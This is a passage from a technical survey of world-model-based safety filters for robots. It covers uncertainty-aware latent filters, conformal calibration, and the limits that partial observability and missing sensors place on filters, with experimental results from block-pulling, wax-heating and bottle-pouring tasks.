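This again confines the robot to known behaviour, but that behaviour no longer has to come from an expert or a successful run. Seo and colleagues' filter also counts random movements and recorded accidents as familiar, and uses the classifier to exclude the accidents. The robot can therefore do things no demonstrator did, if the recordings contain enough similar transitions for the model to predict the result.

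To choose $\epsilon$, Seo and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from data kept out of training. For the Jenga task described below, they kept back 30 runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90 per cent of the transitions stayed below, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the filter will treat no more than a tenth of its transitions as unfamiliar.

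This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous situations the filter will catch, because nobody can collect a representative sample of situations that are missing from the data. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can also be wrong for familiar transitions.

### How caution makes up for missing accidents

In one driving test, Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 1,000 drives that never entered either of two forbidden strips. Although the filter had seen no failures, its safety value was right about 94 per cent of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe states. When they judged only how familiar each latent state was, and not the transition that led to it, accuracy fell to about 78 per cent. Loosening the threshold by 0.3 also reduced accuracy, to 71 per cent.

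That test favoured the method, because the places the car had never visited were also the forbidden ones. In a second test, with a round obstacle in the middle, driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar. To keep the filter from being too cautious there, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to exempt everything beyond the edge. They could do this in a simulator, but a robot with only a camera can't tell harmless unfamiliar places from dangerous ones this way.

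The second test also shows how much the extra caution is worth with different amounts of data. Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 drives by an expert that never entered an unsafe state, then added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives the accuracy of the safety value, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Random drives added | Share of recorded states that were failures | Original filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
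|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With 50 random drives, the original filter misclassified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, and the new one 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starting points, with the car facing the obstacle, the new filter kept it safe 82 per cent of the time instead of 63. Over all starting points there was no improvement (97 per cent against 98), because most of them were easy. With 500 random drives the two filters were equally accurate, so treating unfamiliar states as dangerous helps most when there are few recorded accidents.

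### Pulling out a block

Seo and colleagues next used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. They also tried a filter that had seen only 1,500 successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as a failure, which is close to learning what is allowed from demonstrations alone. Each filter protected the same controller from 1,000 starting positions:

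| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Labelled failures and confinement to successful behaviour helped about equally, and combining them prevented more failures than either alone. But the combined filter replaced more than a third of the controller's actions and left more runs unfinished. A variant that did not separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures, at 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

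A filter can also make a robot less safe. With another controller, trained to copy 200 safe runs, the original filter increased failures from 44 to 51 per cent. Its fallback actions came from the same overconfident predictions as its warnings, so an intervention could cause an accident. The uncertainty-aware filter cut failures to 15 per cent, though the share of unfinished runs rose from 4 to 28 per cent. When Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the uncertainty-aware filter reduced the first controller's failures from 52 to 22 per cent, while the original filter reduced them only to 49 per cent.

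The real-robot test used Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. The recordings consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 in which the tower fell, and 150 random movements that did not touch it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. With the original filter, the tower collapsed in 82 per cent of the replays, even though they had raised that filter's threshold so that it would intervene earlier. With the new filter, it collapsed in 8 per cent. The comparison gives little indication of how often the robot would finish its task, because a replayed recording cannot adjust after the filter changes one of its actions.

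The tower always had the same arrangement. The filter could not protect a very different tower, but it could detect that the situation was unfamiliar. If even the fallback action is unfamiliar, the program stops the robot and signals for help. In trials, larger changes to the scene triggered a stop, but a new colour for the target block did not. Stopping is sensible for an arm next to a tower of blocks, but it would be less suitable for a car at speed or an arm holding a heavy object in the air.

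### What a probability guarantee covers

Seo and colleagues could guarantee a low rate of false alarms, but not of missed dangers. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims to limit both by calibrating the world model and the safety classifier, then planning with a margin for their errors.

To calibrate the classifier, the program sets aside some images of violations and records the classifier's score for each. A high score means "safe", so a high score for a violation is a dangerous mistake. The program then raises the threshold for "safe" until at most a chosen share of violations would pass. With 99 such images and a permitted share of 5 per cent, it sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score, counting any score below zero as zero. Raising the threshold also causes more false alarms.

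For the world model, the program compares predicted latent states with the ones that followed in recordings kept for calibration. It finds an error bound that each step should exceed with a probability of at most $\delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a plan. With $\delta=0.1$ and ten steps, that is 1 per cent per step. By adding up these risks, *Pixels to Proofs* shows that

$$P\big(s_k\in\mathcal{R}_k\ \text{ for all } k=0,\ldots,T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

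Here $s_k$ is the real latent state at step $k$, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ is a region around the planned state, called a *reachable tube*. The planner also chooses how to correct errors, which keeps the tubes narrow. It accepts a plan only if the tubes lie entirely on the safe side of the classifier's threshold.

The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the tubes, but whether everything in the tubes is allowed depends on the classifier. The classifier's calibration holds for violations that resemble the held-out images. A planner does not choose states at random, so it may favour those the classifier wrongly rates as safe, as LS3's planner sometimes did.

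The theorem also assumes that prediction errors during planning resemble those in the calibration data, and that a linear approximation of the dynamics is good enough for the controller to keep its corrections within the tubes. To make the first assumption more plausible, the planner must keep the tubes inside a region that contains most of the calibration states, which is another way of confining the system to known behaviour.

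The guarantee covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, so the risk over a whole run can be higher, as with SAVED's $\beta$. The permitted error was 0.1 on two tasks but 0.4 on a task with a rope, where the guaranteed probability of safety is therefore at most 60 per cent. The robot did much better than that in practice.

In the rope task, two simulated arms had to carry a rope over a bump. In another, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above nine centimetres. In the third, a two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range of angles. The table gives the share of about 35 runs per task without a violation:

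| Method | Rope | Cube | Two-jointed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with no constraints | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Constraints, but no tubes or familiar region | 78% | 25% | 100% |
| Constraints and familiar region, but no tubes | 69% | 31% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Confining the planner to familiar states made little difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from the margin for prediction errors. The full method reached the goal in 89 per cent of the rope runs, while the unconstrained planner reached it in all of them. Surprisingly, the latent safety filter led to more collisions on the rope task than using no filter. Part of this may be due to how the filter was set up, since *Pixels to Proofs* tested its own version, but Seo and colleagues also found that the original filter could increase failures.

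The filter's abrupt switch may be another weakness. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter waits until the last moment and then takes the most protective action, regardless of the task. *Pixels to Proofs* mentions later work that uses smooth control barrier functions on latent states. Like the barrier in SECURE, these can gradually limit a robot's approach to danger.

The labels for the three tasks came from short rules in the simulator: a range of joint angles, a maximum height, and a formula for the lowest point of the rope. The program could place the robot in a forbidden position, render the image and label it without anyone causing an accident. A person can write down such constraints once the coordinates are known, but calibrating a classifier for spilled sweets would require many correctly labelled images of real spills. *Pixels to Proofs* also includes a test with a real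 rope and two real arms, but only of the basic planner, with no safety constraint.

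## When the sensors do not show the danger

A pan of wax can look the same on camera whether it is warm or about to overheat. A safety classifier that receives only the image must give the same answer in both cases, however well it has learned. This problem is called *partial observability*, which means that the sensors do not reveal everything that determines what happens next. It limits any safety function that uses only the current image, including the latent safety filters of the previous section and the human judges in ReQueST.

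Suppose the same image appears 100 times in the recordings, and the wax is safe in 90 cases and too hot in 10. A rule that allows the image is wrong 10 times, and a rule that forbids it is wrong 90 times. More recordings would give a better estimate of these proportions, but would not separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. A designer who wants to miss no dangers has to accept all 90 false alarms.

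### A safe-looking image can recur

In LS3, Wilcox and colleagues treat each camera image as a complete state. An image from a successful run therefore counts as safe. But the same image can recur when the hidden part of the state is different, and the actions that worked before may then cause an accident.

Suppose a person demonstrates how to tilt an opaque bottle over a table. She can feel its weight, so she tilts it only when it is empty. Nothing spills in any of the recordings, and all the images go into the safe set. Later, a robot that cannot feel weight tilts a full bottle, sees the same images and spills the contents. More demonstrations from her would not help, because her caution depended on information that the recordings lack. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* deals with systems like this, where hidden variables can make recorded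 statistics differ from what a controller encounters when it acts. It proposes safety certificates that hold with a certain probability.

A few recorded failures may not correct the mistake. If 90 per cent of the visits to an image belong to successful runs, LS3's formula gives the image a safe-set score of 0.99 with a discount of 0.9. That is above the cut-off of 0.8, so the planner would treat the image as a good place to end a plan. The uncertainty-aware filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures, but that does not help here because the image is familiar.

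### What memory can recover

A robot can sometimes work out a hidden quantity from what it has seen and done. The standard tool is a *belief state*, which gives each possible state a probability based on the whole history of observations $y$ and actions $u$:

$$b_t(x)=P(x_t=x\mid y_0,u_0,y_1,\ldots,u_{t-1},y_t).$$

Suppose the bottle is equally likely to be full or empty, and the robot's arm visibly sags in 80 per cent of lifts with a full bottle and 10 per cent with an empty one. If the robot lifts the bottle and sees no sag, the probability that it is full falls to

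$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 0.18.$$

After a second, independent lift without a sag, the probability falls to about 0.05. But if the arm is so stiff that full and empty bottles produce the same images, the probability stays at 0.5 after any number of lifts.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also uses the *belief support*, the set of states that still have a probability above zero. A program that allows only actions safe in all these states would still block tilting the bottle after two lifts, because the bottle could be full. A limit on probability is less strict. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a filter that corrects actions based on the belief state and aims to guarantee a chosen probability of safety over a whole mission.

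Computing an exact belief is often impractical when the state has many dimensions. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) instead estimates only how likely each action is to cause a violation soon. This is easier to learn, but the estimate still depends on the recent history containing some sign of the danger.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) uses a small system to work out when a hidden quantity makes safety impossible to guarantee. The filter receives the visible quantity $x_1$ but not the hidden quantity $x_2$. The visible quantity changes at the rate $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, where $u$ is the action and $c$ sets how strongly $x_2$ affects $x_1$. In turn, $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ up or down. Without that influence, $x_2$ shrinks at the rate $a\,x_2$, or grows if $a$ is negative.

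If $c$ is not zero, the hidden quantity affects the visible one, and a program with memory can calculate it as $x_2=(\dot x_1-u)/c$. A small $c$ makes this calculation unreliable. With $c=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in $x_2$.

If $c$ is zero, $x_2$ does not affect the sensor readings, and the outcome depends on $a$. When $a$ is positive, $x_2$ stays within limits as long as $x_1$ does, so a safety margin is enough. For example, suppose true safety is $1-x_1-0.5x_2$ and the filter uses $1-x_1$. If the filter's value is 0.5 and $x_2$ can be at most 0.8, true safety can be up to $0.5\times 0.8=0.4$ lower, which leaves at least 0.1. When $a$ is negative, $x_2$ can grow without limit and no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues prove that in this case no program that receives only $x_1$ and the actions can distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one,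 even with a complete record of both inputs.

They give a physical example with a pole balanced on a cart. The controller receives the pole's angle and its rate of change, but not the cart's position or speed. In two simulated runs, the pole moved identically, but one cart reached the end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the other reached the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A world model could predict without error everything the controller observed and still give no warning that the cart was about to reach the end of the track.

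A margin can also be so wide that it prevents the task. A hot plate cannot heat wax above the plate's own temperature, so the wax's hidden temperature has a limit. But if the plate is hotter than is safe for the wax, the only margin that covers the worst case is to keep the pan off the plate.

### A filter that avoids seeing the damage

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests latent safety filters on dangers that a colour camera shows late or not at all. The first test uses a simulated vehicle on a hot plate. The vehicle can warm up safely, but it burns if its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate, while an infrared image shows the heat directly.

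Researchers recorded 4,000 random drives and trained one filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. When the vehicle started cool and stationary on the plate, the filter with infrared drove it off before it burned, while the colour-only filter kept it there.

This happens because the safety value is calculated by choosing actions that keep the classifier's predicted score high. If the vehicle stays on the plate, the camera never shows a burn, but if it leaves, the camera may show one. Staying is therefore rated safest, even though it makes the burn certain. The classifier's rule about burnt vehicles was not wrong, but it could be applied only to burns that the camera had already shown.

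In the physical version, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to stop the wax from overheating. Kim and colleagues used a colour camera and a thermal camera to record 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down by remote control. A program labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75. By then, the colour image usually showed that part of the wax had melted.

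The filter trained and run with only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With both cameras, it lifted the pan every time.

The colour-only world model had a recurrent memory, so in principle it could have estimated the temperature from how long the pan had been on the plate. But the researchers trained the filter from recorded segments of five frames, at three frames per second. Each segment covers less than two seconds, which gives little information about how warm the wax already was.

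### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

The wax is an example of what Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*, in which the latent state does not contain enough information to determine whether the current situation is safe. In a *prediction gap*, the model can detect a failure once it happens but cannot predict it in time.

They studied the prediction gap by having a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Spilled grains were visible on the table, but before a spill the camera gave little indication of whether the bottle held rice. A second world model also received data from touch sensors, which could reveal the bottle's contents.

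On recorded runs kept out of training, the two models had almost the same F1 score, 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 with touch. Where their predictions differed, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time. Kim and colleagues then looked only at action sequences that caused a spill. The camera-only model underestimated the risk in many of them, giving a spill a lower probability than the model with touch did. High average scores can hide this failure because most moments in a recording are easy to classify, and only a few require the model to predict a spill before it is visible.

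### Measuring what an image reveals

To detect estimation gaps before a robot has an accident, Kim and colleagues measure how much an image $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. This is the *mutual information*,

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label before anyone sees the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes, from 0 for an uninformative image to 1 for one that fully determines the label.

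Accuracy is a poor substitute when most images are safe. Suppose that 15 of 100 frames are unsafe. A classifier flags 4 of those 15 and correctly clears 83 of the 85 safe frames. Its accuracy is 87 per cent, but a program that calls every frame safe would score 85. *Balanced accuracy* averages the success rates for the two groups separately:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{4}{15}+\frac{83}{85}\right)\approx 0.62,$$

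where guessing would score 0.5.

The mutual information between the classifier's answer and the label is also low. Before the classifier answers, the entropy of the label is about 0.61 bits. Of the 6 flagged frames, 4 are unsafe, and of the 94 cleared frames, 11 are unsafe. The average entropy of these two groups, weighted by size, is about 0.54 bits. The answer therefore removes only about 11 per cent of the uncertainty about the label, although the classifier is 87 per cent accurate.

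The measurements for the wax were similar. A classifier using the colour camera had an accuracy of 0.870 but a balanced accuracy of 0.626. The colour image removed an estimated 22 per cent of the uncertainty, the thermal image 80 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent.

Kim and colleagues cannot calculate $H(Y\mid X)$ exactly for images. They instead freeze the world model's image encoder, train a simple classifier on its output and measure how well the predicted probabilities fit the true labels. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the classifier's, then

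$$I(Y;X)\ge H(Y)-H(P,Q),$$

where the cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$ is larger when the classifier's probabilities are worse. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the image shows the danger. A low one is harder to interpret, since the encoder may have discarded something useful or the simple classifier may have failed to find it. For the wax, they also had only four recorded runs left for testing, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

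The measure also concerns only the present label, so it can miss a prediction gap. To detect such a gap, Kim and colleagues compare predicted outcomes with real ones, as they did for the rice.

### Dangers that the encoder discards

A low estimate may come from the encoder rather than the camera. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines a simulated ball that has to travel through a maze in which a block may appear in different places. The camera shows this danger, but the world model learns mainly to predict its own next latent state, which it can do without tracking the block.

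They compared three ways of using safety labels. One trains a classifier on the finished world model, another adds the labels to the world model's own training, and the last trains a separate encoder only on the labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 per cent of all dangerous actions:

| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
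|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of goals but often hit something. The first filter stayed within the 2 per cent limit overall but accepted 15 per cent of the actions that the block made dangerous. A filter can therefore meet a guarantee about the average danger and still hardly detect one type of danger.

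Mootz and colleagues tested the latent states directly with 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same push safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the finished world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter with a separate encoder distinguished 86 per cent of them.

They also propose a way to measure how many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded dangerous one. The share was at least 94 per cent for the first two designs and about 45 per cent for the separate encoder. A real classifier can make finer distinctions, but the separate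 encoder also led to the fewest refusals of safe actions.

The separate encoder did worse in the tests with the planner, where the ball hit a wall in 6 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent for the other two filters. The experiment used only one maze and one kind of world model. A separate encoder also cannot recover something that the camera never recorded.

### Extra sensors during training

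For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and thermal images. After training, the robot no longer needed the thermal camera.

| World model | Pan lifted | Thermal brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Both cameras | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour camera, with thermal images in training | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

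The additional training did not add information to the colour image, and mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. But the model learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, so the filter could now choose the right action, although it still could not detect when that action was needed. The colour-only filter had not learned this, so it often intervened but left the pan where it was.

The filter with both cameras usually acted just before the limit of 0.75. The filter that had thermal images only during training acted earlier and much less consistently, so it would often interrupt heating that was still safe. These interruptions do little harm when the safe action is to lift a pan, but they would be a serious problem in a process that needs the heat.

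*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses extra information in a similar way for reinforcement learning. During training, the part of the program that estimates future rewards and violations receives information from the simulator that the finished robot will not have. The part that chooses actions uses only camera images, but training pushes its latent states towards ones that include the extra information. Across five simulated tasks, the resulting policies had almost no violations, and training took 28 per cent longer than without the extra information.

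Their theory compares two estimates of future reward. The first averages the best result available in each possible state, and the second uses the best single action given the robot's uncertainty. They prove that the first is never lower, and conclude that extra information leads to better policies. But the first estimate can be too optimistic for a robot that lacks this information when it acts. Suppose pouring from an empty bottle earns 1, spilling from a full one earns −10, and holding the bottle still earns 0. If full and empty are equally likely, the first estimate is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$. A robot that cannot tell them apart expects −4.5 from pouring, so the best it can do is hold the bottle still and earn 0.

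Huang and colleagues apply the same inequality to violations and conclude that agents without extra information underestimate their risk. The proof does not seem to support this, because it assumes that the agent always picks the highest-value action, and a safe agent does not try to maximise its violations. The experiments are better evidence for the method, although extra information did not help on every task. A version that trained a fully informed teacher and had the robot copy it did much worse, because the robot could not see what the teacher was responding to.

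### Calibrated caution

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and made the filter more cautious. The filter predicts the highest chance of a spill during the next actions and keeps the bottle still if that chance reaches a threshold $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, the method that *Pixels to Proofs* uses. They used 50 recorded spills and aimed to accept at most 12 per cent of the action sequences that cause a spill.

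In effect, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. If a new spill is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance that its prediction lies below the threshold is about $6/51$, or just under 12 per cent. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, because the camera-only model had given very low probabilities to many real spills.

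| Sensors | Full bottle: robot poured | Empty bottle: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both filters allowed spills in 14 per cent of the trials with a full bottle, which is close to the target. But the camera-only filter stopped 82 per cent of the harmless pours, compared with 40 per cent for the filter with touch. A filter that can hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones has to stop most pours from both to prevent most spills.

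As with *Pixels to Proofs*, the guarantee covers only failures that resemble the recorded ones. The method also required 50 real spills, which matter little with rice but would be unacceptable with boiling oil.

### Adding the missing sensor

The filters that could measure the danger while running avoided most of these compromises. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Safe-Night VLA, a robot system that adds thermal and depth sensing to a model originally trained on colour images. The system keeps the original model unchanged and trains only the part that produces actions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that hardware limits what safety software can achieve, and gives the example of a robot with no sense of smell that serves spoiled milk.

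Adding a sensor requires someone to know what is missing. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which they already knew that heat or weight mattered, and acknowledge that such gaps are harder to find in more complex surroundings. Their measure does not remove this difficulty, because it needs correct safety labels, which for the wax came from the thermal camera. If nobody had thought to measure the temperature, the wax would have looked fine in the recordings.
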